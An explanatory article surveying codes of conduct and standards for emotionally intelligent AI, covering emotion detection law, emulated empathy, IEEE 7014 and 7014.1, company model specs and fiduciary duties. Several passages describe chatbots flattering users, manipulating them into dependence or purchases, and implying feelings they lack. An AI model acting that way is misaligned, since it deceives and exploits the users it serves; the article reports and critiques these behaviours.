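# Codes of Conduct for Emotionally Intelligent AI: Rules on Detecting and Responding to Users' Emotions, and How to Enforce Them

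## What emotionally intelligent AI does and why people want rules for it

Emotionally intelligent AI is software that infers how a person feels, responds as though it cared, or does both. It includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, call-centre systems that analyse a caller's voice, cameras that classify facial expressions, and companion chatbots such as Replika, which simulate a personal relationship with a user over many conversations. The name does not imply that the software has feelings. Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025), in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, see no reason to think current systems are conscious, and consider only how well a system senses emotional cues, explains them, responds to them, and adapts as a conversation goes on.

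Rules of conduct deal mainly with two abilities, detecting emotion and responding to it. A product can have one without the other. A shop camera can sort faces into happy and unhappy without addressing anyone, and a recorded message can apologise to callers for the wait without any software measuring their mood. The two abilities also cause harm in different ways. Detection can expose or mislabel people who never speak to the machine, while a response helps or harms people through what they then believe and do.

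### Two ways of detecting emotion

A code of conduct needs to define emotion detection broadly, as any inference an AI system makes about what a person feels, whether from face, voice, body signals, text or behaviour. The older technique is a dedicated classifier, a program that only attaches emotion labels to recordings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) described the procedure in comments to the Dutch data-protection authority. The system takes in a source, such as audio or video, extracts key components (such as the pitch of a voice or the position of the corners of a mouth), and matches them to an emotion. According to *Affective Computing and Emotional Data* (Fabiano, 2025), classifiers usually use convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in images, for faces, and recurrent networks, which process a sequence item by item, for speech and text. The classifier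 outputs a label such as "angry", and another program or a person decides what to do about it.

Many developers took their emotion labels from the theory of basic emotions, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous. It holds that anger, fear, disgust, sadness, happiness and surprise each have a characteristic facial expression in many cultures. McStay and Bakir, two researchers at Bangor University in Wales who have done much of the work on rules for this technology, regard that theory as outdated and inferring inner states from outward behaviour as unreliable.

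A language model has no such list. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of human writing to predict what text comes next, and much of that writing consists of people confiding in one another, consoling and advising. Suppose a user types that she has cancelled on her friends again and can't see the point of Saturday. No component has to label the message "sad" before the model can answer. The words themselves change which continuations are likely, and after words like those the likely continuation is a gentle one. Detection and response happen together, and no label need ever appear in a log for an auditor to inspect or for the user to dispute. (An operator, meaning the company that offers the system to users, can still add a separate detector, for instance to flag signs of suicide, or can simply prompt the model to name the user's mood.)

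Much of the law depends on this technical difference, most visibly in the European Union. The EU's AI Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is roughly data from technical processing of a person's body or behaviour, such as face, voice or gait. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat every such system as high-risk unless the Act bans it. Organisations that use a permitted system must tell the people exposed to it. The ban covers inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical and safety purposes.

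None of this applies to a chatbot that processes only typed words. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban does not cover inferring emotion from written text, because text is not biometric data. However, since 2 August 2026 the Act's transparency article has required the chatbot to be designed so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

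The ban can treat similar systems differently. An interview system may record that a candidate is smiling but may not infer that the candidate is happy, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25* says that typing style counts as biometric data. So if one program inferred an employee's emotion from the rhythm of their keystrokes as they typed an email, and another inferred the same emotion from the email's words, only the first would break the ban.

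Products that combine these techniques are even harder to classify. *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (Bakir and McStay, 2024) gives the example of a system that combines voice analysis with a language model, using what a person says to refine what it infers from how they say it. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is also unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcription tool that can also infer the speakers' emotions. Anyone writing a code for chatbots therefore has good reason not to copy the AI Act's definition, which would leave out most of what a text-based companion does. Statutes on companion chatbots, such as California's, define their scope by the type of product instead, so they can cover systems that never process a face or a voice.

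### Emulated empathy

Emulated empathy is behaviour by which a machine appears to understand and care about a person's feelings without feeling anything itself. Bakir and McStay define it in terms of weak and strong empathy. Weak empathy means sensing, reading, profiling or judging people's states and behaviour, and interacting with them accordingly. Strong empathy adds fellow-feeling, solidarity, a sense of being present with the other person, and responsibility toward them. A machine emulates empathy when it uses weak empathy to appear to have the strong kind.

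In an interview with the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers), a professional body that also publishes technical standards, McStay gave the example of someone lost in a building with a meeting about to start. A passer-by who has felt that mild panic recognises it and feels some pull to help. A machine has never had that experience, though it might well classify the hesitation correctly and give good directions. McStay accepts that kind of help but objects to letting people mistake the machine's empathy for the human kind, and above all to a show of care whose real purpose is to draw out personal data.

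Psychologists divide empathy differently, though they don't agree on a definition. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis remarked in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Davis and his co-authors would rather research claims named the parts of empathy than used the general word. They list three parts: modelling what another person thinks or feels, catching a similar emotion oneself, and being concerned for the other's welfare. Weak empathy corresponds roughly to the modelling. None of the three parts is responsibility, which Bakir and McStay include in strong empathy. Responsibility may be the most useful element for a code of conduct, because a rule can settle which company is answerable when a machine's comfort does harm, even though it can't make the machine feel sorry.

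A machine without feelings can produce convincing sympathy. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, compares the process to averaging many people's guesses at the weight of a cow, where individual errors cancel out and the average lands close to the truth. A language model blends a vast number of human attempts at consolation, and the clumsy parts tend to drop out. Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues reviewed studies in which people frequently rated AI replies as more empathic than replies by humans, including physicians, therapists and trained crisis responders. The ratings fall once people learn that a machine wrote the words, even when the words are identical. Disclosure rules that require telling users they are talking to a machine therefore correct a false belief, but may also take away some of the comfort.

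### Use, hopes and fears

Emotional use of AI is now common, though the surveys measure different things. The pollster Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most companion users must have had one too. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to the chatbot, the chatbot affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Opinions of the companions varied widely by country, with almost half of the young Australians who had one calling the relationship high-quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

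According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with language models. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the model a friend. These are general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, which suggests that rules covering only companion apps would miss much of the relevant conduct. The share of adults is similar on a narrower measure. The Association for Psychological Science cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults, and 13% of adolescents, had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

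Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Machines*, think that emotionally intelligent AI could support mental wellbeing and reduce loneliness. Another hope is that it could help in a crisis. If someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts at two in the morning, it could immediately direct them to a hotline. It could also support older people, people in remote places and others who struggle to find anyone to talk to.

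People fear that emotionally intelligent AI could manipulate users. Parks and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that encourages users to buy advertised products as comfort items. Another fear is emotional dependence, which has no agreed definition. Here it means relying on an AI for emotional support in a way that harms the user or displaces human relationships. People also fear for their privacy, because an operator could secretly collect data about users' mental states and sell it to advertisers.

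People's hopes and fears about these products mostly attach to the same features. Chavan and colleagues trace both the appeal and the risk of dependence to systems that are available around the clock, affirm the user and rarely challenge them. The affirmation easily turns into sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. A rule that forbade warmth would remove the comfort along with the danger, so codes have to set out how much warmth is acceptable and in what circumstances.

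### What kind of rule a code of conduct is

A code of conduct is a written set of rules for how an AI system, and the companies behind it, should treat users. The developer builds the system and the operator offers it to users, though one company may do both. Professional bodies, companies and governments can all write such codes. What a code can achieve, for example in stopping chatbots from passing for human, depends heavily on whom it binds.

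A principle might read "AI should be honest about what it is". Nearly everyone can agree to that, but it doesn't obligate anyone in particular. It also leaves hard cases open, such as whether one notice at the start of a months-long conversation is enough, or whether a character in a role-play may claim to be human.

A technical standard goes into more detail. Experts write it under the procedures of a standards body, and it binds the organisations that adopt it, or that accept it in a contract. The IEEE (2026) approved one for this field on 12 February 2026, under the number 7014.1, as a "recommended practice" for emulated empathy in general-purpose AI. According to the Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, around 70 people worked on it for 18 months and arrived at 29 recommendations, openness about being a machine among them. No company has to follow any of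 them. The Lab hopes that regulators and courts will cite the document as evidence of what reasonable design looks like, which would give it some force over companies that never adopted it. (McStay belongs to the Lab and chaired the working group, so this is partly an author's hope for his own work.)

A company rule binds the company that writes it and, through the company's terms of use, can also bind businesses that build on its models. For example, a developer might decide that its model must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, and train the model accordingly. Company rules affect what users see more directly than other forms of rules do, but the company can change them at any time.

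A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and an authority can punish a breach. The AI Act places the duty to disclose on the "provider", meaning the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The duty also applies to providers outside the Union if they offer the system in the Union.

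Lawyers call codes, standards and guidelines "soft law" when no court or regulator enforces them directly. In practice, soft and binding rules work together. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission wrote them to help the national authorities that enforce the Act. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* describes a closer link, in which organisations may demonstrate compliance with the Act's transparency duties by following a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content. *Emulated Empathy* (McStay, 2025) argues for combining soft law with regulatory safeguards. The combination is practical because a working group can spend 18 months on the details of simulated affection, which few legislatures will do, but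 has no power over an operator that ignores the result.

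## Codes and standards written so far

Engineers' committees, a therapy-chatbot company, a non-profit, academics and the large AI developers have published rules for emotionally intelligent AI. The oldest predate ChatGPT by about five years. Most have similar rules on honesty, but they differ greatly in how specific they are and in whether anyone has to follow them.

### Two early codes

Affective computing is an older name for technology that detects or simulates emotion. The IEEE Global Initiative's *Affective Computing* (2017) is a chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a book of ethical recommendations that volunteers wrote within the IEEE. The chapter is not binding. Its committee called the contents "candidate recommendations", and according to a disclaimer, they are the members' informed opinions rather than the IEEE's position.

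The committee's main worry about detecting emotions was that facial expressions may not be universal, so a system trained on faces from one culture may not work in another. Its rules on responding to emotions concern "intimate systems", by which it largely meant sex robots. Under these rules, the systems should not isolate users from other people, and their designers should publicly acknowledge that they can cause jealousy between human partners. Sellers should never market an AI as a person. Most of these rules would also make sense for a companion app without a body.

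The committee recommended that intimate systems avoid psychologically manipulating users, unless the user knows about the manipulation and has opted in. Because the recommendation sets no limit on what this consent covers, a user could tick a box on the first day, and the companion could then make her feel guilty for months whenever she tried to log off.

The company X2AI, or X2, wrote a code for its own chatbot, Tess, which gave people emotional support by text message and similar channels. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Digital Health Organizations* (Joerin, Rauws and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company built the code from the overlap between the American Psychological Association's principles for psychologists and an AI code in a UK House of Lords report. Rauws founded and ran X2. The code binds X2, which also offered it to other firms as a template. A board of outside academics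 advises the company on ethics twice a year, and its chair attends X2's board of directors as an observer.

Several of X2's clauses are concrete enough to copy. Before the first conversation, Tess asks whether the user understands that it is neither a person nor a crisis service, and gives contact details for a crisis service. It gives the details again if the user later indicates a crisis. In the version X2 sells to employers, a human counsellor can take over the chat, and the user learns of the switch. X2 also promises never to sell user data or provide it for any commercial purpose.

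The company called its main safeguard "AI on a leash". Professionals wrote and approved almost every sentence Tess could produce, and experts reviewed any change that the machine learning suggested. No language model can work under that rule, because it composes a new reply each time. The code also has few rules on detecting emotions. X2 watched for errors in identifying them, but Joerin and colleagues set no limits on which emotions Tess might infer. The code also permits some "self-disclosure". When Tess asks a user to describe a relaxing activity, it might mention that it enjoys surfing the web. A user who has just confirmed that Tess is not a person will probably take this as a pleasantry, but it is still a claim that Tess has an inner life.

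### The Hume Initiative

The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* apply to any technology "explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion". Hume AI, which sells emotion-sensing voice software, launched the Initiative as a non-profit and requires its own customers to accept the guidelines. Other developers can sign in support. An ethics committee wrote the principles, and the Initiative consulted AI researchers, social scientists and lawyers about particular uses. The word "explicitly" makes it unclear whether the guidelines cover general chatbots, which respond to emotional cues whether or not anyone designed them to.

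The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* sets out six principles. Beneficence, from which the other five derive, permits a product only if its benefits to well-being substantially outweigh its harms. Among the others, scientific legitimacy requires rigorous evidence for claims about what a system can do, and inclusivity requires developers to test that the product works fairly for each cultural or demographic group it affects. Transparency requires giving people the information they need to decide about using the product. Consent requires the continuing, informed agreement of everyone affected, which a shop would find hard to obtain if it used a camera to classify the faces of passing customers.

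The sixth principle, emotional primacy, concerns what a system optimises for and is the most useful to a drafter. The committee wants emotion detection to serve only goals aligned with the user's well-being, never purchases or engagement. If a developer trains a mood-sensing shopping assistant to increase sales, and sad users buy more, the assistant can learn to keep them sad even though nobody at the company intended that. An auditor could check compliance by asking the developer what it trained the system to maximise, without judging thousands of individual replies.

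The Initiative also keeps two lists of uses. It supports uses on the first list if developers follow the principles and mitigate the risks, and it will never support the categories on the second. Developers whose idea is on neither list are supposed to contact the Initiative. The arrangement resembles a licensing system, but developers can proceed without the Initiative's approval.

The principles can also conflict. Beneficence depends on measured well-being, such as health outcomes and reported satisfaction with life. Under the consent principle, however, the people affected are the best judges of whether a product is good for them. A man might love his AI companion and want to keep it while every measure of his health and social life declines. Beneficence would then count against the product, even though consent would count in its favour. Any code that aims to protect users from dependence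 will meet this problem.

### IEEE 7014

IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), known as IEEE 7014, is the organisation's first full standard in the field. IEEE authorised the project in June 2019 and approved the standard in May 2024. According to IEEE, it covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. Unlike the EU's definition of emotion recognition, its scope doesn't depend on biometric data.

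An IEEE "standard" sets requirements, worded with "shall", while a "recommended practice" gives advice, worded with "should". IEEE 7014 is a standard, so a company that claims to conform to it must meet its requirements, but no company is required to make that claim.

*Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (Technology and Society, 2021) is the working group's own account of its first two years. By December 2020 the group had 28 voting members and 85 other interested participants. Some believed in universal ethical answers and others thought ethics depends on local context. They had not reconciled these views, but generally agreed that the group should not prescribe one correct ethics for all circumstances. The group also feared that guidance too open to interpretation "may lack teeth" or serve companies as "ethical whitewashing". As a compromise, it combined normative guidance with tools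 for self-assessment. The weakness of this approach is that companies judge their own products, and two companies with similar products could reach different verdicts in good faith.

The group's chair, Ben Bland, described the main issues in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* while the text was still a draft. On detection, the group was working on privacy, meaningful consent and limits on how companies may use emotional data, which Bland considers more intimate than a name or address. It also wanted system makers to be able to explain to anyone affected how the system selects emotional data, how it builds a model of the person's state, and what it does based on that model.

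A company with a dedicated emotion classifier could give such an explanation fairly easily by naming the camera, the label "angry" and the action that followed. A company using a language model may have no separate label to cite. General-purpose models spread while the group was drafting the first document, and the IEEE authorised a second one for them two months before it approved the first.

### IEEE 7014.1

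IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (IEEE 7014.1) is a 55-page document published on 12 June 2026. It covers general-purpose AI products, such as ChatGPT and Replika, that companies market as companions, assistants, agents, co-pilots or similar partners, and it applies from first concept to decommissioning. It is narrower in scope than IEEE 7014, which provides general principles for all emulated empathy.

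Some evidence supports the choice to include ordinary assistants. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports McStay and Bakir's 2025 survey of British teenagers aged 13 to 18. Of the 1,279 screened, about 79% had used an AI companion. Of the 1,009 users questioned further, 78% used ChatGPT. The survey's idea of a companion is broad, since the most common reason for use was getting advice, and only about 5% gave romance or sex as a reason. Even so, just over half of the users had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once.

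About 70 people agreed on the text through the IEEE's consensus process, which ended in a ballot. Participation was uneven across the world. McStay, who chaired the group, told the IEEE in 2024 that this was largely due to time zones, because only very committed volunteers join calls in the middle of the night. He wanted the organisation to let members work and vote at different times.

#### Disclosure

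The group considered the central harm to be that users mistake weak empathy, a system's ability to read and respond to emotions, for strong empathy, which is human fellow-feeling. To remedy this, McStay says the product should explain weak empathy to new users and repeat the explanation during long sessions, and the interface should flag replies that simulate support. For example, if a user writes that her father has died and the assistant replies that it is so sorry, a small label might mark the sympathy as simulated.

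This goes further than a notice that the user is talking to a machine. In the British survey, 77% of the teenage users knew that AI cannot feel, but 56% believed that AI companions can genuinely think. They presumably knew that ChatGPT was software, so a notice to that effect would not have corrected their belief about what it understands.

The group did not treat every illusion as wrong. *When is Deception OK?* (Bakir, Bennet and colleagues, 2024) discusses when deception might be acceptable. According to the Emotional AI Lab's summary, however, a product must not deceptively imitate real or living people.

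#### Sycophancy

The Lab groups sycophancy with manipulation and "engagement tricks", and contrasts these with designing for users' well-being. The grouping makes sense because flattery is often a by-product of what a company measures. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A company that also judges new versions by how long people stay in the app has two reasons to keep the version that flatters more. Telling the model to be frank will not achieve much while those incentives remain.

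A company that took the recommendation seriously would change what it measures. It might ask users a week later whether the advice had helped, or have experts rate replies for accuracy. The assistant could still be warm. If a user says he is leaving his job to sell candles, it can be kind about his ambition and also point out that his expected income won't cover the rent.

#### Dependence

For dependence, the remedies are to detect early signs and steer distressed users towards human help. An operator could look for long nightly sessions, or for a user who says she has stopped seeing friends. But nobody can check compliance unless "early signs" has a threshold. One operator might step in after a week of long nightly sessions and another after a year, and both could say they had followed the advice.

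Detecting dependence also conflicts with the standard's privacy protections, which extend to emotional and biometric signals. To notice dependence, an operator has to monitor the intimate behaviour that users would most like to keep to themselves. A drafter could reduce the conflict by requiring the operator to use what it infers about users only to protect them, and to delete it afterwards.

Dependence also matters when a product changes or closes. Chavan and colleagues note that when Replika's maker altered or removed features such as erotic role-play, users reported grief and betrayal much like what people feel after losing a human relationship. IEEE 7014.1 covers decommissioning, so its scope includes shutting down a companion. A code could require notice of such changes and time for users to save their conversations.

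#### Digital copies of the dead

A "ghostbot" is a chatbot that imitates a dead person, typically using their messages or recordings. The IEEE group treated ghostbots as a matter of both consent and grief. Consent protects the person who died, whose private messages become material for a product. The mourner may find comfort in the imitation or may find it harder to accept the death.

The dead person's consent and the mourner's wellbeing are separate concerns. A woman might agree before she dies to let her husband have a ghostbot of her, and he might then talk to it every evening for years. A ghostbot might also help a grieving son even though his father would have hated the idea. Drafters have to decide who may consent for someone who left no instructions, and what happens when relatives disagree. Selling ghostbots by subscription makes this harder, because a widower has a reason to renew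 if the ghostbot tells him it misses him.

#### Other recommendations

One section covers intimate and sexual interaction, including consent, age verification, misuse of deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and the risk that a product makes harmful behaviour seem normal. Another topic is fiduciary responsibility, which concerns whose interests the AI serves. McStay and Bakir list "fiduciary misalignment" among the risks specific to emulated empathy, alongside addiction and detachment from reality. A simple example would be a companion that consoles a user and then recommends its maker's premium plan.

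### Proposals from researchers

Some researchers have published shorter lists. Ziv Ben-Zion, a neuroscientist, proposed four safeguards in a one-page *Nature* comment, *Why we need mandatory safeguards for emotionally responsive AI* (2025). Chatbots should keep reminding users that they are not human. They should flag language that suggests serious distress and point the user to help. They should not engage in romantic intimacy or conversations about death or suicide. Finally, clinicians, ethicists and specialists in human–AI interaction should help audit these systems.

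The third safeguard is much stricter than anything in the summaries of IEEE 7014.1, which regulates intimate interaction without forbidding it. It is also risky to apply literally, because a chatbot that breaks off whenever someone mentions suicide could abandon the user who most needs a hotline number. The limit therefore has to allow for the second safeguard. A ban on discussing death would also turn away recently bereaved people, many of whom want only to talk.

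*Feeling Machines* came out of a five-day spring school at Sorbonne University in April 2025. Its 24 authors, many of them early in their careers, make ten recommendations, including transparency, certification, human oversight, long-term research and adapting systems to different regions. In their argument, Chavan and colleagues also call for clear labels on simulated emotion and limits on its use where people are especially vulnerable. They want humans to stay involved when systems are used in mental health, caregiving or education.

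Chavan and colleagues want user education as well as transparency, because even users who know they are talking to a machine can become deeply attached to it. Certification would probably have the largest effect, because someone other than the developer would review the product. It would also need the most further work, since someone would have to choose the certifier, pay for the reviews and decide whether an uncertified product may stay on sale.

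### What companies tell their own models

The large developers publish rules for their models' behaviour and use them in training. OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, have included a section against sycophancy since at least February 2025. If a user gives an opinion along with a question, the model may reply warmly and empathise with the reasons for the opinion, but it should not change the substance of its answer merely to agree.

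The rule did not stop OpenAI from releasing an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had included no test specifically for sycophancy. Drafters should therefore include a test with each clause.

In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec on respecting users' ties to the real world. The model should avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on it. If a user says she prefers the model to her friends, it can accept the compliment graciously while encouraging the friendships. The same revision extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania.

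Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, Claude should not flatter users or try to increase engagement or reliance as ends in themselves. It should not tell even the white lies that ordinary politeness allows, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

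Anthropic judges whether a person's reliance on Claude is acceptable by asking whether they would endorse it on reflection. A retired man who enjoys discussing his day with Claude might well endorse it, while a student who has gradually stopped answering her friends might not. This test accounts for what people want for themselves better than a fixed limit on hours would, but an outside auditor would find it much harder to apply because it depends on what the user would think after reflection that may never happen.

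Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, has relied more on notices and restrictions. It tells users that the character is not a real person, and points them to a crisis line when they type certain phrases about self-harm. In November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. None of these measures limits how much affection or praise a character may give an adult.

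Advertising can undermine such notices. According to McStay, Replika's marketing has called it "the AI friend to fall in love with", and Nomi's has described its companion as having "a soul". A code that governs only the conversation would not cover those claims, although they shape what the user believes before the first message.

### Whether soft law has any force

Companies can ignore most of these documents. An operator that follows the advice on sycophancy may lose users to a rival that doesn't, and no authority will punish the rival.

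Defenders of soft law reply that it is quick to write and easy to revise. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* adds that governments see these advantages and set up more soft-law programmes than any other type of organisation does. More than a dozen governments, for instance, have issued guidelines for self-driving vehicles. The British government has also issued safety guidance for AI products in schools, which warns against systems that imply they have emotions or personhood, or that cultivate personal relationships with users.

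The comparison with vehicles is imperfect. A crash is public and expensive for the manufacturer, which therefore has its own reasons to follow good safety advice. A companion company may earn more from a user who becomes dependent, and nobody else may see the harm. Articles in a 2021 special issue of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine stressed the need for aligned incentives and concluded that soft law alone cannot solve every governance problem. Another article in the magazine argues that AI soft law, which has no constitutional authority, must earn credibility through who takes part, how they work and what they produce. IEEE 7014.1 does fairly well on process and less well on participation, given the time zones. It came out only in June 2026, so it is too early to judge whether companies will adopt it.

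McStay concedes much of the criticism. He thinks a standard "counts for little until regulators give it teeth", which they can do by citing it in codes of practice, procurement requirements or compliance guidance. A health service, for example, could refuse to buy any chatbot whose maker does not follow IEEE 7014.1. He also argues that regulators will finish much sooner if they adopt an existing text than if they define intimacy from scratch. He and his colleagues are already briefing parliamentary groups and regulators in Europe.

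In June 2026 the British government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, along with restrictions on "similar intimate functionalities" in other chatbots. Nobody has yet defined that phrase. McStay proposes defining it as emulated empathy, a design property found in every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm.

That definition would suit a duty to inform users, since every warm assistant could reasonably come with an explanation of what its warmth is. It suits an age restriction much less well because, read literally, it would restrict nearly every mainstream chatbot for under-18s, including one that only offers encouragement with algebra homework. McStay's answer to the critics is therefore a persuasive reason for regulators to start from IEEE 7014.1, but they could not simply copy it into law. They would have to choose which recommendations become duties,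 replace "should" with "must", and set thresholds for terms such as dependence.

### The clauses side by side

The table lists the main clauses a drafter could borrow. For the IEEE standards, it lists the themes that the working groups have described publicly.

| Code | Whom it binds | On detecting emotion | On responding to emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Global Initiative, 2017 | Nobody | Do not assume that facial expressions mean the same in every culture | Do not isolate users; do not market AI as a person; manipulate only if the user opts in |
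| Joerin and colleagues (X2), 2020 | X2 | Monitor for errors in identifying emotion; never sell user data | Use replies that professionals have approved; offer crisis contacts and, in some versions, a human counsellor |
| The Hume Initiative | Hume AI's customers; others by choice | Use detection only for goals aligned with well-being; obtain informed consent | Never use emotion as a means to sales or engagement |
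| IEEE 7014, 2024 | Companies that claim to conform | Protect intimate data; explain how the system models a person's state | Assess the ethics of simulated emotion throughout the product's life |
| IEEE 7014.1, 2026 | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator adopts it | Protect emotional and biometric signals; look for early signs of dependence | Explain weak empathy and repeat the explanation; avoid sycophancy; address consent and grief in ghostbots |
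| Ben-Zion, 2025 | Nobody | Flag language that suggests serious distress | Give repeated reminders; no romantic intimacy; no conversations about death or suicide |
| Chavan and colleagues, 2025 | Nobody | Tune systems for different regions | Label simulated emotion; keep humans involved in sensitive settings; certify products |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | OpenAI | Recognise signs of self-harm, delusion and mania | Do not change an answer merely to agree; do not encourage isolation or emotional reliance |
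| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Anthropic | Pay attention to the user's long-term well-being | No flattery or white lies; foster only reliance the user would endorse on reflection |
| Character.AI's safety measures, 2024–2025 | Character.AI | Respond to certain phrases about self-harm | State that characters are not real; no open-ended chat for under-18s |

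## Establishing who benefits when an AI detects emotion

To apply a rule like the Hume Initiative's principle of emotional primacy, a drafter has to work out whose interest a particular act of detection serves. The technology alone won't settle this, because the same inference can help or harm a user depending on who sees it. Suppose a phone app infers from a woman's slowing speech that she is depressed. If only she sees the result, she may understand how she has been feeling and see a doctor, but if her employer sees it, she may lose a promotion.

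### Who gets the inference

Access to an inference of depression "makes all the difference", Greene writes in *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence*, a 2020 report for the non-profit Partnership on AI. The report drew on conversations with more than 200 people. Someone drafting a code can start by listing everyone who might receive the inference or feel its effects.

| Party | What it might gain | What the person might lose |
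|---|---|---|
| User | An explanation, earlier treatment | Peace of mind, if the inference is wrong |
| Operator | A better service, or a customer who is easier to keep | Time and money |
| Developer | Data for improving the model | Control over intimate conversations |
| Advertiser | A moment when the person is easier to persuade | Money spent in a low mood |
| Employer | Early warning of stress or absence | A job or promotion |
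| Insurer | A better estimate of future claims | Affordable cover |
| State | A chance to prevent a suicide, or a way to watch its critics | Liberty |
| Bystander, whom the system observes by chance | Usually nothing | Privacy, without ever having used the product |

Medical-privacy law does less than people often assume to keep such information from the parties in the lower half of that table. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy statute, covers health plans, certain care providers and their business associates. Greene pointed out that it almost certainly does not cover a music service, online game or fitness watch that infers depression from how its users speak or behave.

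The public seems to dislike several of these uses. Greene cites a British poll in which only 4% approved of analysing job candidates' faces for personality and mood. In an American poll, 15% thought it acceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how people respond to public advertising displays, and 54% did not. (The second result is ambiguous, because some people may have objected to advertisers identifying them rather than to the mood-reading.)

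The user's interest can't always be the only standard, however. The oil company Chevron analyses its truck drivers' faces for fatigue. A driver may resent the camera, but other people on the road have a strong interest in his staying awake. Greene leaves open when "the best interest of the data subject" is the right test. A reasonable answer is to make it the default, and to require anyone who departs from it to name the other people who benefit and show that they do.

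### Separate duties for developers and operators

Ong (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, divides responsibility between developer and operator so that neither can blame the other when something goes wrong. Ong calls the person whose emotions the system reads the "Emoter", and requires that the system benefit the Emoter more than it harms them.

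Under "Provable Beneficence", developers must show that the detector measures what it claims to, minimise bias, check that the system works on new groups of people, and disclose how they built it and where it fails. These tasks fall to developers because usually nobody else can inspect or retrain the model. Ong cites a study in which two commercial products rated African American sportsmen as showing more negative emotions than white sportsmen, even after the researcher controlled for how broadly they smiled. A bank or school that bought such a product would be unlikely to find the fault on its own.

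The operator's duty is "Responsible Stewardship". It must fix the purpose of detection in advance, check whether the actual results match the intended ones, obtain consent and protect privacy, and train the staff who use the system. Ong's example is a bank that starts reading customers' expressions "to better understand our customers". At first it uses the data to improve service in its branches. Later, someone tries using the same data to predict who will repay a loan. The detector may be useless for that, and the customers only agreed to better service. Had the bank written down a specific purpose, its own staff could have objected. (European data-protection law also limits changes of purpose.)

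Both duties apply when an operator wants to use a system on people the developer never tested it on, such as elderly patients. Ong makes the operator responsible for the deployment, but expects the operator to demand proof from the developer in the contract and to supply data for the test. That check disappears when one company is both developer and operator, as with many chatbots. Ong suggests that operators appoint an internal "consumer advocate" to ask managers how they would feel in the Emoter's place. An advocate with the power to stop a project might partly replace the missing check.

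A larger problem is that accuracy doesn't help a person when the operator's aims conflict with theirs. A hiring tool that correctly detects a candidate's anxiety may harm her more than an inaccurate one. Ong asks how to weigh the candidate's risk against the employer's benefit in hiring, but doesn't answer. In public surveillance, the state both operates and regulates the system, and Ong leaves each society to decide the balance. The framework is therefore useful for assigning tasks once everyone accepts the purpose, but much less useful for judging whether the purpose is acceptable. Ong does ask regulators to pay special attention where people can't opt out.

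### A duty of loyalty

In 2023, Jon Neiditz, an American privacy lawyer, proposed a code that addresses purpose directly, in response to Pi, a chatbot that Inflection AI described as supportive and empathetic. The first of the code's nine principles is "Balanced Fiduciary Responsibility", according to the summary by Losey (2023), in *Code of Ethics for "Empathetic" Generative AI*. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. Under the code, an empathetic AI must put users' interests first, avoid manipulating or exploiting users, and be open about conflicts of interest. In his abstract, Neiditz (2023), in *Code of Ethics for "Empathetic" Generative AI*, warned of the harm empathetic AI could do "in the service of political or other non-fiduciary actors".

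The word "balanced" is a problem because Neiditz also wants the AI to consider public health, social cohesion and the environment, and Losey would extend the duty to all of humanity. A trustee who could weigh the beneficiary's money against humanity's needs would have an excuse for almost any decision. It would be safer to keep the loyalty undivided and limit it with outside rules, as the law does with lawyers, who act for their clients but may not help them commit crimes.

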